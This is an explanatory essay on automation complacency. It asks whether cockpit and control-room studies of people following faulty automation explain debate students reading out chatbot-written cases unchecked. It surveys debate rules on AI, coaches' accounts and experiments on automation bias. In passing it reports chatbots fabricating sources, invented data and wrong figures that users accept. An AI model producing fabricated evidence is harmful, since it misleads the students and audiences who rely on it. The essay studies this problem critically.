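# Automation complacency and debating teams that accept AI output unchecked

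## How do debating teams prepare, and where does AI enter?

Automation complacency occurs when people who work with a reliable automated system stop checking whether it is right, as they often do. Researchers have found this habit among pilots and control-room operators, who then struggled to take over when the automation failed. Chatbots can now write a student debating team's arguments, supply evidence (some of it invented) and draft replies to the other side. Coaches report that some students use this material in debates without checking it. Do the findings on pilots and operators explain why?

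Nobody appears to have run a controlled study of debating teams, so any answer relies on experiments with other people. How well those results apply to debaters depends on how closely a debater's work resembles an operator's. It therefore helps to know first what debaters do.

In competitive debate, teams argue for and against a statement, called the motion, and a judge decides which team argued better. Organisers normally assign the sides, so students often defend positions they do not hold. Each team prepares a case, which is the arguments and evidence for its side. How a team prepares its case depends heavily on how far in advance it learns the motion.

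### Three ways of preparing

In British Parliamentary debate, the format of the World Universities Debating Championship (WUDC), teams learn the motion 15 minutes before the debate begins. Each debate has four teams of two, with two teams on each side. The WUDC manual, last revised for the 2026 championship in Sofia, is the authority on the rules. According to Western Law (2026), teams in Sofia had no access to online resources while they prepared. Each speech lasted seven minutes. One motion was about whether it would serve the American public for the US government to acquire "golden shares" in firms such as NVIDIA, and another was about whether the developing world is likely to become more democratic over the next decade. A pair cannot research questions like these in 15 minutes, so it relies on what the two speakers already know and any general files they compiled beforehand.

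Some other short-notice contests allow a little more preparation time. School teams at the Auckland regional championship get 30 minutes, according to NZ Schools Debating's *Welcome to 2026 Bankside Chambers Auckland Regional Debating Championship* (2026). In the Australian state of Victoria, they get an hour for what organisers call a secret topic. The DAV's *Schools Competition Handbook 2026* (2026) allows them to bring printed material into the room, but not a coach.

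A middle-school league in the New York area spreads preparation out much more, according to *AI Can Prep Your Case. It Can't Save You at the Lectern*, by a coach who writes as fitzyhistory. Students get several topics about a month ahead and may research and write as much as they like. For one tournament in autumn 2025, the topics were New York's plan for city-run grocery stores, the ethics of excavating burial sites, and whether corporations or governments pose the greater threat to free speech. Students learn which motion and side they will debate twenty minutes before the round. They spend those minutes copying notes by hand onto coloured paper, a different colour for each round, and may take only that paper to the lectern. The league wanted to reward long preparation while making sure that students understood what they had prepared.

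In American evidence formats, debaters read out passages from published sources, often from laptops, and argue over what they prove. In top-level college debate, the rules of the National Debate Tournament (2026) call for a topic by mid-August and a tournament in late March or early April, so a team can spend more than seven months on one subject. Each debate includes an hour of speeches and twelve minutes of cross-examination, in which each side questions the other. Each team gets only ten minutes of preparation time for the whole round, and any overrun comes out of its speaking time.

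### Advance preparation, the preparation window and live use

A team can get text from a chatbot at different moments, and the clock presses on it very differently at each.

AI has the most to offer during advance preparation, in the days or weeks before a tournament, when a team also has the most time to check its output. *The Role of AI in Debate*, from the US high-school federation NFHS, describes tools that summarise academic articles, refine arguments and suggest counterarguments, and warns that they sometimes fabricate sources or misinterpret data. According to fitzyhistory, a middle-school student with basic prompting skills can have a structured case for both sides within minutes, a job that used to take weeks. Much of this preparation happens at home, so coaches see little of it.

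The preparation window is the short fixed time, often 15 to 30 minutes, between learning the motion or side and speaking. Students can use AI text in this window without opening a chatbot. In the New York league, they copied from screens full of text they had generated earlier. Any explanation based on time pressure has to account for the fact that these students had a month to check their material and twenty minutes to copy it. A student who put off reading it until the day had left both tasks for those twenty minutes.

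Live use means consulting AI during the preparation window or the debate itself. *AI Tools & Debate*, by the debate coach Shipe, describes one version in which an AI tool "listens" to the round and the debater then prompts it for a summary of the speeches or an outline of the next one. A college debater who did this would have to do the prompting and any checking during the speeches, cross-examination and ten minutes of preparation time.

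Tournaments also have gaps between rounds, which don't fit neatly into any of these. Ashanty Rosario, a high-school student, recalled in an *Atlantic* essay quoted in NextDraft's *Up For Debate* that debaters used chatbots during these gaps to do research and construct arguments. A team between rounds has more time than a team in the preparation window, but it may have just lost and may not yet know the next motion.

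### How teammates divide the work

Debate formats assign speaking roles, but teams divide the research however they like, so the person who delivers an argument is often not the person who found it.

The World Schools Debating Championships (WSDC), a contest between national school teams, gives each speaker an unusually explicit role. Under WSDC guidance from the 2023 championship in Vietnam, the first speaker for the motion defines it, opens the arguments and announces how the three speakers will share the case. The second speaker answers the other side and extends the arguments. The third mainly rebuts, and may add a new argument only if the first speaker announced it. Each of these speeches lasts eight minutes. The first or second speaker then gives a four-minute reply speech comparing what the two sides contributed. Later speakers therefore build on material that a teammate has already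 presented to the judge. If the first speaker relied on a false figure, the other two must defend it, work around it or hope that nobody questions it.

In American college debate, each partner on a two-person team gives a nine-minute speech to build the case and a six-minute rebuttal, but research can involve many more people. The National Debate Tournament rules allow consortia of up to five teams from several colleges, with a shared coaching staff and a system for sharing all evidence and arguments equally among the students. A debater in a consortium may read a passage that a student at another college found months earlier.

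Speakers were reading out cases that someone else had prepared, without knowing them well, long before chatbots. The coach fitzyhistory says this has been a weakness of debating for decades. But the coach also remembers that before AI, experienced students spent the twenty-minute preparation window passing sheets of paper back and forth and talking their teammates through arguments they had built themselves, so someone on the team could usually explain the case.

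Rebuttal is the hardest part to hand over in advance to a teammate or a chatbot, because it depends on what the other side says. A team can prepare for likely objections, but the last speeches have to respond to the arguments actually made in the debate.

### What the rules allow in late 2026

The National Speech & Debate Association (NSDA), the largest organisation for school debating in the United States, serves more than 140,000 students and coaches a year, according to its *2025-2026 High School Unified Manual* (2026). It has had rules on generative AI since 2023, according to an NSDA committee agenda (2024). For debate events at the 2026 National Tournament, the NSDA let students use AI to find articles, ideas and sources. Students could not cite AI as a source, and they had to provide, on request, the original source of anything they quoted or paraphrased. This safeguard is weaker than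 it may look, because a team can produce an article that none of its members has read.

The NSDA's *Competition and Rules Leadership Committee November Meeting Minutes* (2025) record a member's proposal to ban AI in debate and in Congress, an event that imitates a legislature. On 11 November 2025 the committee rejected the proposal and reaffirmed the existing rules, citing doubts about enforcement and a wish to teach students to use AI ethically. It had some reason to worry about enforcement, since at the same meeting it discussed protests from that year's National Tournament alleging that spectators had communicated with debaters by laptop or phone. The association's next recorded step was in May 2026, when its board agreed to set up a working group on AI in its 2027 financial year, according to the NSDA's *2026 Spring Board Minutes* (2026).

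Other school associations have similar rules on AI text. OSDA bars students from using it as evidence or presenting it as their original work. CEESA, whose handbook covers a group of international schools, lets students use AI during preparation for research, fact-checking and counterpoints if they critically assess its output.

Debate organisations differ more over what they allow during a round. WDCA tells its judges that teams can be online and do electronic research during the debate. WIAA's 2025–26 state procedures permit computers, require that any internet access be open to both teams, and forbid competitors and coaches to communicate once a round has started. NCFCA, a US league for homeschooled students, lets debaters keep their devices during a round but not research with them. Shipe, who coaches in that league but does not speak for it, reads this as ruling out AI for any purpose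 once the round begins. Shipe recommends using AI beforehand to brainstorm and organise notes, as long as students double-check the results. The league's rules, updated in August 2026, still allow devices in the round with restrictions (NCFCA, 2026).

International tournaments have mostly taken the simpler step of banning devices. The World Schools championship (WSDC) did so early. Its 2023 rules required debaters to hand every device to a coach or team manager before preparation began in impromptu rounds and before the debate in prepared ones. The rules exempted debaters who could not take notes by hand and debates that illness had forced online. A later WSDC briefing bars technology during any debate, apart from a basic stopwatch and approved exceptions. A notice to returning participants on the World Scholar's Cup's *Calendar & Registration* page announces a new "no devices" policy for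 its 2026 team debates. Among university tournaments, the Australasian and Asian championships in British Parliamentary format reportedly banned all use of electronic devices in 2026, with the world championship due to follow. Some national contests have similar rules. The Reagan Foundation's *Competition Expectations*, for a US high-school series, requires all materials to be on paper and bars laptops and tablets from the rounds.

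Many tournaments banned looking things up on a phone during preparation long before ChatGPT, so not all of these rules are a response to chatbots. A device ban also stops only live use. A student can print an AI-written case at home and take it into a World Schools prepared round or a Reagan Foundation debate without breaking the rule on devices. For World Schools impromptu rounds, WSDC also prohibits case files and any paper with writing on it, leaving the team with dictionaries and a single encyclopaedia or almanac. A debater could still memorise what a chatbot wrote the week before.

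### The terms from automation research

Checking an output means comparing it with something independent of it, such as a gauge, a source document or one's own reasoning. Asking the same chatbot whether its statistic is correct is not a check, because its answer is not independent.

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less often than the situation calls for, usually because it has been reliable and people are busy with other tasks. A debating team shows it if nobody opens the sources a chatbot cites for a fourth tournament because its citations held up at the first three and the team has speeches to practise.

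Automation bias is relying on an automated cue instead of searching for and weighing information oneself. A debater shows this bias by asking a chatbot for the three best arguments and adopting them without looking for others or checking whether the three are any good.

An omission error occurs when someone misses a problem because the automation did not point it out. For example, a chatbot's list of likely objections might leave out the strongest one, and a team that trusts the list would prepare no answer to it.

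A person makes a commission error by following wrong automated advice, either without checking it or despite contrary information. For example, a speaker might read out a chatbot's wrong unemployment figure when the report on the desk has a different number.

The out-of-the-loop problem is the loss of understanding and skill that makes it hard for people to take over a task from automation. An example is a debater who has let a chatbot do all the reasoning and cannot reply when an opponent questions one step of it.

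Overreliance is a broader term than automation complacency. It means accepting automated or AI output when it is wrong, whatever the cause. A twelve-year-old who has never learned to look up a source can overrely on a chatbot as badly as a pilot can on an autopilot. But the pilot had a habit of checking that reliable automation could weaken, while the twelve-year-old may never have had one.

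## Do debating teams accept AI output without checking it?

Some teams accept AI output without checking it, according to coaches and students who have watched them. Nobody has counted how many do, or compared teams that use chatbots with teams that don't. Several different failures are also easy to confuse, because a team can check an AI-written argument carefully in one way and not at all in another.

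### Three ways to check an argument

Suppose a chatbot gives a team this argument for a debate on city-run grocery stores: a 2019 report found that a public store cut food prices in a small Kansas town by 12%, so New York's stores would make food cheaper too.

A debater can do a source check by finding the report and seeing whether it gives that figure. In a reasoning check, the debater works out whether the conclusion follows. For instance, if the town had no other grocer, its prices reveal little about New York's. In an explanation check, the speaker has to say in their own words why a public store would charge less.

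An argument can pass one check and fail another. A team may confirm that a cited report is genuine but still draw a bad conclusion from it. A speaker can explain an argument well even if the report behind it doesn't exist. A researcher may check both the source and the reasoning, then give the argument to a teammate who doesn't understand it.

Judges and coaches can hear when a speaker fails to explain an argument, and they can often spot a bad inference, but they can't tell a made-up report from a real one until somebody looks it up. Their accounts will therefore tend to mention confused speakers more often than false evidence, regardless of which is more common.

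### A middle-school tournament in 2025

The most detailed account is by Stephen Fitzpatrick (fitzyhistory), the coach in the New York-area league whose students copy their notes by hand before each round. He writes the newsletter *Teaching in the Age of AI*. According to AI-Proof's podcast episode *How AI is Transforming Education*, he has taught history at Hackley School in Tarrytown, New York, for over three decades.

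In autumn 2025 he judged at a full middle-school tournament for the first time in more than a year. During preparation time, almost every screen in the cafeteria showed what he took to be AI text, because it had emojis and dense bullet points. The students copied it out in near-silence, which he had never experienced at a middle-school event, and he suspected that many had never read it.

He then judged four rounds on two motions. Schools used largely the same cases, with the same three points on each side and the same evidence. Three sixth graders (about 11 or 12 years old) built an argument on strict scrutiny, the toughest test that American courts apply to a law, but could not pronounce "constitutional" or explain what the First Amendment protects. When opponents asked questions, most students repeated their script, offered platitudes or searched their paper for an answer. Fitzpatrick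 writes that he could also tell when third speakers had a chatbot write their closing speech in advance, because they stressed points that their teammates had barely mentioned and brought in new arguments, which the rules forbid at that stage.

These students failed the explanation check in front of a judge. They had probably skipped the reasoning check too, since a student who doesn't know what the First Amendment protects can hardly judge whether an argument about it holds up. Fitzpatrick does not describe doing a source check or finding a false citation, so the evidence may have been good. If it was, the students accepted material they didn't understand, but they did not overrely on AI in the strict sense of accepting wrong output.

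The near-identical cases support his belief that chatbots wrote them, because he had heard much more variety in hundreds of earlier rounds. They are weaker evidence that the teams didn't check the output, since a team could examine a standard argument, find it sound and keep it.

His comparison with the past relies on memory, and other things changed besides chatbots. Debates moved online in 2020, and he says debaters got into the habit of reading from screens then. Beginners were also often badly prepared before AI. He recalls that typically half the debaters in the room would realise in a panic, during the preparation window, that they had done far too little. Beginners in 2025 had pages of text, so they may have done no less checking than earlier beginners but had more to check.

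Some students at the tournament did understand their material. They could trace their reasoning, explain their evidence and answer difficult questions. Fitzpatrick doesn't think it matters whether AI had helped them with research. He also reports that his high-school parliamentary tournaments, where teams must prepare from their own knowledge, have become livelier since AI arrived. He thinks the format attracts students who have little interest in using AI, so the rules may not be the only reason.

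Another veteran coach came away from a middle-school tournament much less worried. According to *In which we discuss AI in debate* (2026), a blog post about an event that March in the CFL, another American league, AI came up only "peripherally". The coach would ban AI-written cases on their own team but is happy for students to use a chatbot to find expert opinion. The post is weak evidence that the students there were checking their work, because it is mostly the coach's opinion on how debaters should use AI and describes no speeches.

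### Accounts from debaters and campaigners

A competitor preparing for the World Universities Debating Championship reportedly used AI as heavily as Fitzpatrick's middle-schoolers, but more carefully. She and her partner chose the questions and topics, and a chatbot wrote the whole casefile, a collection of arguments and examples for use in many debates. She read the entire file for mistakes before the competition, then read some of it out word for word in a round about a common currency for the Pacific Alliance, a Latin American trade bloc. She considered it much like any other casefile, because she still had to decide which parts to use and when.

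A judge could not have told from the reading alone that she had checked anything. For the same reason, the copying in Fitzpatrick's cafeteria proves little by itself about whether students checked the output. His evidence about how students answered questions is stronger.

Reading for mistakes is a reasoning check, and it would also have helped her explain the material. Whether she checked sources depends on what she compared the file with. Someone who knows a subject well can catch many errors by reading, but a plausible invented figure is hard to spot that way. Nobody has tested how many mistakes she missed. She was an experienced university debater describing her own diligence, so her account is weak evidence of what a typical school team does.

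*I'm a High Schooler. AI Is Demolishing My Education* (Rosario, 2025), an essay in the *Atlantic*, mainly argues that students who hand their work to chatbots stop learning to think for themselves, and it mentions false evidence only in passing. Rosario joined the debate team around 2023–24 and saw chatbots used between rounds, but says that many students avoided them. Rosario complains of "cookie-cutter AI arguments with polished and possibly invented data", suspecting that competitors were skipping source checks, but does not describe tracing a statistic and finding it false. The essay also describes a time when chatbots were much weaker than they are in late 2026, and Rosario had stopped loving debate because of them.

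Campaigners have made a broader complaint about AI use during rounds. In *Ban the Use of AI in Speech and Debate Rounds*, a petition started in October 2025, they write that one of their novice teams learned that its opponents could use AI as much as they wanted during a round, on the grounds that the NSDA's rules did not prohibit it. The campaigners do not say whether the opponents used it.

They also argue that students who use AI skip evaluating evidence and identifying fallacies, but they give no example of a team that did this. The petition, which had 166 signatures when archived, is better evidence of how some debaters felt about AI than of how their opponents behaved.

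### A study of classroom debates

Researchers have barely begun to study this question. *Decoding Human and AI Persuasion in National College Debate* (2025), a paper on evidence in American college debate, notes that few studies have explored how language models might help students prepare. *Artificial Intelligence, Debate, and Education* (Lepp and Majhail, 2026) discusses AI's effects on critical thinking, research and writing in high-school debate, but it is an essay by debate educators and students and does not measure whether debaters check AI output.

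The closest thing to a study of debating teams comes from a university classroom in Shenzhen, China. In *Breaking Barriers or Building Dependency?*, Zhang, Sun and An (2025) followed 22 students on a design history course through three debates over four weeks. Each side had five members and one laptop running ChatGPT 3.5, which they could use during the ten minutes of preparation and the debate itself. The researchers recorded the debates and interviewed every student.

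Some students treated the output much more critically than others. One selected ChatGPT's replies and used them directly as rebuttals. Another used them in the team's closing summary to present its "final, strongest argument". A third said, "We subconsciously believe that AI's responses make sense", and added that the answers saved effort by settling some disagreements within the group. But another student said the group criticised ChatGPT's opinions before using them and did not treat it as an expert. Several students picked out a few points and developed their own arguments from them.

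Much of what students described as filtering had little to do with accuracy. One student's group kept relevant replies and threw out off-topic ones. Some students searched for more examples to back up an AI-generated one, which could make a case more persuasive without showing that the original example was true. Others asked ChatGPT to explain its answer in more detail, which could prepare them for an explanation check but gave them nothing independent to compare the answer with. Zhang and colleagues list four ways individual students used the output, and none involves opening a source to confirm what ChatGPT wrote.

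The topics may partly explain this. "Is ornament crime?" depends more on taste and interpretation than on statistics, so the students had fewer facts to look up. They also had a lot to read, because ChatGPT produced 59 replies averaging 640 words, or roughly 6,300 words per team in each debate.

This is direct evidence that some students in a debate use AI text with little scrutiny and others criticise it first. It cannot show how common either habit is among competitive debaters, because these students were on a design course, the researchers had asked them to use AI, and no team debated without it. The researchers also aimed to describe how students worked with ChatGPT, not to count the wrong answers they accepted.

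### How often do other students check?

Students in general say they check AI output. Fan and Liu (2026), in *Impacts of generative AI skill development on academic adaptation and learning outcomes*, surveyed 313 university students in China in July and August 2026. Of these students, 91.6% agreed that they verified AI output, and 74.4% agreed that they had become better at evaluating its accuracy.

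Fitzpatrick's tournament would be hard to explain if debaters were equally careful. But when Fan and Liu interviewed 18 of the students, they found that the students verified AI output in different ways. One, who had run into fabricated references, would ask the chatbot for a link to a paper and then check that the paper existed. This is only part of a source check, because a real paper may not support the claim. Another went back to original sources to verify what the AI had reported. A third took agreement between different AI tools as a sign that an answer was right. This would be a poor test for a debater, because if chatbots give many teams the same three arguments, as Fitzpatrick believes, their answers will often agree whether or not the arguments are good.

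Students may also misjudge their own reliance on AI. In an experiment reported in *Students' Reliance on AI in Higher Education* (Pitts, Rani and colleagues, 2025), students' ratings of their own overreliance correlated only moderately with their measured behaviour (0.355, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

Asking students about one piece of work in detail gives a better idea of what they did. For *How undergraduate physics students use generative AI for computational modeling* (2026), Fredly, Odden and Zwickl interviewed 19 students at the University of Oslo about a project from autumn 2024. Students who used AI to find information said they checked it against textbooks, teachers or other sources they trusted. Students were less careful with code. Everyone who generated it with AI inspected it, but many only glanced over it to see whether it "looked right".

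One student used AI to translate a complex program from one programming language to another and had to trust it on mathematics he didn't know. Another made his project so complicated with ChatGPT's help that he could no longer explain his own code. These students did source checks but skimped on reasoning checks, and some would have failed an explanation check. A debating team could easily do the same by looking up its statistics and skimming the argument that connects them. The physics students could at least run their code and see whether the result was plausible, but a team may not find out that an argument fails until an opponent attacks it.

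Software students in Canada worked in groups more like debating teams. Cassee, Akirmak and colleagues (2026), in *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment*, studied 43 students at the University of Victoria who built software in teams of four or five over a semester. Their teachers encouraged them to use AI. In one focus group, the moderator asked what students did when they didn't know how to check something the AI had told them. One student said they would "try to keep going". Another answered, "Cross your fingers", and four others nodded.

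These students knew that they might be accepting mistakes. A member of one team explained that they saw no reason to distrust the AI because "None of us felt like we knew more than the AI did". Another student, asked about checking answers when stuck, said they switched to a different AI model, which kept giving similar answers. Automation complacency describes this poorly, because many of these students lacked the knowledge to check the answers. The same may be true of sixth graders reading out constitutional law.

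Some of the software students did check. One who had work experience with the same tools reviewed all the AI-written code and made sure to understand it. Another team accepted whatever the AI produced until their project failed badly. The members then spent three hours watching tutorials on the software framework they were using, and began to use AI more sparingly.

Cassee and colleagues did not try to count how many students had stopped judging the AI's work. Their focus groups also left out some teams that had serious conflicts or members who hadn't contributed, so the teams they heard from may have cooperated unusually well.

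The problem barely showed in their multiple-choice and rating questions, and emerged only when students described their experience in their own words. Even then, students repeatedly denied letting AI make design decisions, though some gave examples in which it had effectively done so. A questionnaire asking debaters whether they check AI output would probably have the same weakness. A more informative test would be to plant a few false claims in an AI-written case, give it to teams to prepare, and count how many of the claims they repeat in the debate.

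## What did cockpit and control-room studies find about unchecked automation?

In the early 1990s, researchers began testing whether people who work with automation notice when it fails. They plant a few failures in a system that otherwise works well, give people the means to notice them, and count how many they miss. People with the automation generally do worse on those failures than people without it, but they tend to do better on everything else.

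### Monitoring as one task among several

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence that complacency makes people worse at catching automation failures. Investigators were already blaming accidents on complacent pilots. In the study, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer for four 30-minute sessions. They steered by hand and managed the fuel while an automated routine watched for system malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed.

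The researchers varied the routine's reliability, meaning the percentage of malfunctions it detected. Reliability stayed either high or low throughout for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others. After about 20 minutes, participants using a routine with constant reliability were substantially worse at spotting its failures than those using one with changing reliability.

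People may stop watching an automated system simply because it has become predictable, even if it performs poorly, since the constant condition included steadily poor automation as well as steadily good. If so, a debating team could become complacent about a mediocre chatbot as well as an excellent one.

When monitoring was their only task, participants detected failures very efficiently, regardless of changes in the automated routine's reliability. Their monitoring slipped only when they also had to steer and manage fuel themselves. This counts against the simplest account of complacency, in which people come to trust a machine and so stop caring whether it works.

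The study measured how many failures people detected, which only imperfectly indicates how often they checked the display. A participant who missed a malfunction may have been neglecting the display or have glanced at it just before the malfunction appeared. Later experiments came closer to distinguishing these two explanations.

### Following an aid against the gauges

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave people a decision aid, a system that recommends an action and leaves the decision to a person. In *Automation*, her final report to NASA on the research, Skitka describes how 80 undergraduates each completed eight simulated flights of about eight minutes. Their most demanding task was to continuously keep a symbol on a moving target with a joystick. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone.

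Half the students had an aid that announced these events and told them which button to press. It failed on 12 of the 100 events. On six, it gave no alert, and a student who missed the event made an omission error. On the other six, it gave an instruction that the gauges or map contradicted, and a student who followed it made a commission error. The researchers had told students that the aid could fail in both ways and that the gauges and map were always right, so students could catch its failures by checking them.

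The averages per student were as follows.

| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct responses to the 88 events the aid got right | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Events missed, out of the 6 on which the aid was silent | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Wrong instructions followed, out of 6 | 3.92 | – |
| Correct responses across all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed about 40% of the six events it failed to flag, while students without it almost never missed them, so the events were easy to notice. The true gap may be larger, because the researchers counted any button press, even a wrong one, as a sign that the student had noticed the event. Students made even more errors when the aid gave wrong instructions. They followed nearly two-thirds of these instructions, and 23.1% of students followed all six.

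Students who used the aid still did better overall than those without it, handling about eleven more of the 88 ordinary events correctly but about six fewer of the twelve on which it failed. If error rates stayed the same, the aid would have to fail on roughly a fifth of events before people were better off without it. This assumes that every mistake is equally serious, which is seldom true in a cockpit and may not be true in a debate, where a single invented statistic could discredit a speaker.

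Students followed most of the aid's wrong instructions even though they knew it made mistakes. On average, they thought it was about 82% reliable, when it was really 94% reliable, so blind faith in the aid does not explain their errors well.

Answers to Skitka's questionnaire may partly explain why. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the gauges and map made more errors. The correlation was 0.44 for omission errors and 0.66 for commission errors, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors of both kinds. However, these answers came from 39 people after the task, and some who had relied on the aid may have explained this to themselves only afterwards by deciding that the aid was responsible for the gauges and map.

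In Aviation Today's *Safety in avionics blindly following the computer* (2000), Skitka suggests that people prefer the option that takes the least thought. Her team also suggests that people may treat a computer as a teammate and make less effort, as they do in groups, or defer to it as an authority. The article adds that pilots who haven't been following events closely may doubt themselves and assume that the computer has information they missed. Some of the Canadian software students doubted themselves in the same way.

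Students with the aid steered no more accurately than students without it, and they found the session just as difficult. If they saved any effort by not watching the gauges, it did not improve their other work. In Skitka's follow-up experiment, adding a second crew member did not significantly reduce errors.

### Professional pilots and a false fire warning

Undergraduates with a few minutes' practice may obey a computer because they know so little, so *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, tested professional pilots. These pilots flew "glass-cockpit" aircraft, in which computer screens replace most of the traditional dials, and the experiment allowed them to make both omission and commission errors.

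Aviation Today describes an experiment in which pilots made simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. During preparation, the researchers reminded them that an engine fire would show up on five other indicators besides the computer's warning message. On the flight, the computer falsely announced a fire, and nearly all the pilots shut down the engine.

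Afterwards, the same pilots said on a questionnaire that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs it would be safer to leave the engine running. They knew the right procedure and had heard the relevant part of it shortly before, but did not follow it. This is another reason to distrust surveys, such as Fan and Liu's, in which people report how carefully they check.

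Obeying a fire warning is unusually easy to justify, though, because ignoring a real fire can destroy the aircraft, while shutting down a healthy engine usually leaves others running. Some pilots may have reasoned this way in the moment, even if they rejected the reasoning on paper. The result also lacks a comparison with pilots who had no computer warning, so it can't show how much the automation influenced their decisions.

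In one experiment, which Aviation Today mentions briefly, 25% of pilots with paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75% of crews whose equipment sensed the problem for them. Sarter and Schroeder (2001) studied how pilots dealt with ice on the wings or tail. An aid that identified the type of icing helped pilots respond correctly when it was right, but when it was wrong they did worse than pilots with no aid, even though they could feel from the aircraft's motion that something didn't fit. A wrong aid did more harm when it also recommended what to do. A chatbot that supplies a finished argument is more like an aid that recommends a response than one that only gives information.

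### Looking without seeing

These experiments don't show whether people who accept a wrong instruction never look at the gauges, or look and still side with the computer. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) distinguished the two by making people click on each instrument they wanted to read.

The researchers trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system normally kept oxygen, cabin pressure, carbon dioxide, temperature and humidity within range by itself. When something broke, an alarm came on, and the student had to work out which of nine faults was responsible and order the right repair. Tank levels, flow readings and graphs stayed hidden until the student clicked on them, then appeared for ten seconds each. The software logged every click. Students also had to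 record the carbon dioxide level every minute and respond quickly to an icon that appeared at random.

Fourteen students diagnosed all the faults themselves. The other 42 had an aid that named the fault. For some it also listed the steps to take, and for others it carried out those steps once they confirmed the diagnosis. The researchers told these students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. The aid was right throughout practice and for the next 18 faults before it made a mistake.

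Of the 42 students, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly. The amount of help made no significant difference: 43% of students accepted the wrong diagnosis when the aid only named the fault, 50% when it also listed the steps and 36% when it carried them out. With 14 students in each group, the experiment could have missed a small or moderate difference.

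Click records showed that only seven of the 18 students who accepted the wrong diagnosis had skipped part of the check. The other 11 accepted it despite opening every reading they needed to expose the mistake. Students who caught the mistake had slowed down and spent longer on each reading than before, while those who missed it had kept to their usual pace.

Manzey and colleagues suspected that these students had looked at the readings without taking them in, so they tested the idea on another 88 engineering students. This time they stopped the simulation as soon as a student accepted or rejected the aid's wrong diagnosis, and asked what the student had just seen. Eleven students had accepted it, for the following reasons:

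- Six had not opened all the readings they needed.
- Four had opened them all but could not report them correctly. Three of these four said that the nitrogen flow was at its standard level, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was actually much lower.
- One had seen and understood the contradiction, but followed the aid anyway and could not clearly explain why.

Of the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall all the readings they had checked. The numbers are small, but they suggest that people who side with the computer usually fail to take in the evidence, and seldom weigh it and knowingly choose the computer over it. If the same happens with text, a debater could open every source a chatbot cites, see roughly what the chatbot had led them to expect, and miss that the figure differs from the chatbot's.

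Most checking in these experiments was fairly thorough. In the 56-student experiment, students with an aid opened about 93.5% of the readings they needed while the aid was working properly. That share fell as the job got harder, from 97.6% when two readings could settle the matter to 91.1% when students also had to adjust the system and watch what happened. The decline was modest, but the students had been told to check every time, and debating teams don't get a short list of what to check to verify an argument.

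Error rates have also varied widely. Manzey's group ran two earlier studies of similar decision aids, and 21% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis in one and 75% in the other, so there is no single control-room rate to apply to debates.

### How success without checking becomes a habit

Raja Parasuraman, who led the 1993 study, and Dietrich Manzey combined findings like these into a model in a 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*. They argued that people withdraw attention from whatever the automation is handling, and that this causes both complacency and most automation bias.

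1. A person has some tendency to pay an automated system less attention. Features of the system strengthen it, such as high and consistent reliability. So do the person's own traits, such as a favourable attitude to technology or little confidence in doing the task alone.
2. Workload helps to determine whether the tendency affects behaviour. Someone with only one task can afford to watch the system anyway, like the participants in the 1993 study who did nothing but monitor. Someone with several tasks gives more attention to those that the automation does not do.
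3. The person then looks at fewer sources of information, or looks at them less attentively. From the outside, inattentive looking can pass for a proper check.
4. If the automation is right, nothing bad happens. The person has saved effort at no visible cost and becomes slightly more inclined to do it again. Psychologists call this learned carelessness.
5. If the automation is wrong, the person may miss a problem or follow bad advice. Discovering the failure reduces trust and encourages checking.

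Steps 4 and 5 have opposite effects. People using a reliable system have many experiences that each slightly discourage checking and only an occasional one that encourages it. Manzey and colleagues expected a failure to have a much stronger effect than a success, and their experiment with 88 students supported this. Of the 44 students who saw the aid fail at the start of the session, two accepted its wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail.

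One early failure also hurt trust for a long time. Students who had experienced it still rated the aid as less trustworthy than the other students did after 15 correct diagnoses in a row. Their checking stayed high even as their trust recovered. They opened 97.4% of the readings they needed, against 92.0% among students who had not seen a failure. What people say about their trust in a system is therefore not a reliable guide to whether they are checking it. (Some training courses use deliberate failures for this reason.)

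The experiment gave less support to the idea that carelessness builds up with each success. Among students with no earlier failure, six of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and three of 22 did so after 20. The difference was not significant, and it was in the opposite direction from the model's prediction. Students also did not become significantly less thorough about the readings they needed as the session went on. Their trust rose, but over a few hours it did not noticeably change their behavior.

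This may be a fault of the experiment rather than of the model, because operators form habits over months or years, and Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that they had to compress the process into a laboratory session. The 1993 study did find that monitoring declined after about 20 minutes, but its participants had more demanding competing tasks and the automation failed repeatedly. There is better evidence that people check more after a failure than that they check steadily less after each success.

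People must also find out about a failure before it can make them more careful. In Manzey's simulation, a wrong repair left the warning light red, so students soon learned that it had failed. A debating team that reads out a false statistic and wins gets no similar signal that it made a mistake.

The model allows for differences between people, and these differences mattered in the experiment. Almost all the students who had never seen the aid fail skipped some checks, yet only about a fifth accepted its wrong diagnosis. The experiment does not show which traits protected the others.

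### How much checking is enough?

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that researchers had been too quick to call people complacent. A person with several things to watch can't watch all of them all the time, and should look least often at those that seldom go wrong. Even someone who divides their attention perfectly will miss some failures, so a missed failure doesn't prove complacency. To prove it, researchers must work out how often the person should have looked and show that they looked less often.

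Some simple arithmetic shows the force of this. Suppose that a diagnostic aid is wrong once in 200 cases, and each unnoticed mistake costs an hour of repair work. Checking every case would save an average of 18 seconds per case (3,600 seconds divided by 200). If a check takes 30 seconds, it costs more than it saves. An operator who never checked would miss every failure and still be making the best use of their time. If the same mistake could destroy an aircraft, the same reasoning would require a check every time. In general, a check is worth making when

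*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the output is wrong, *L* is the loss that the check would prevent if it is, and *c* is the cost of checking.

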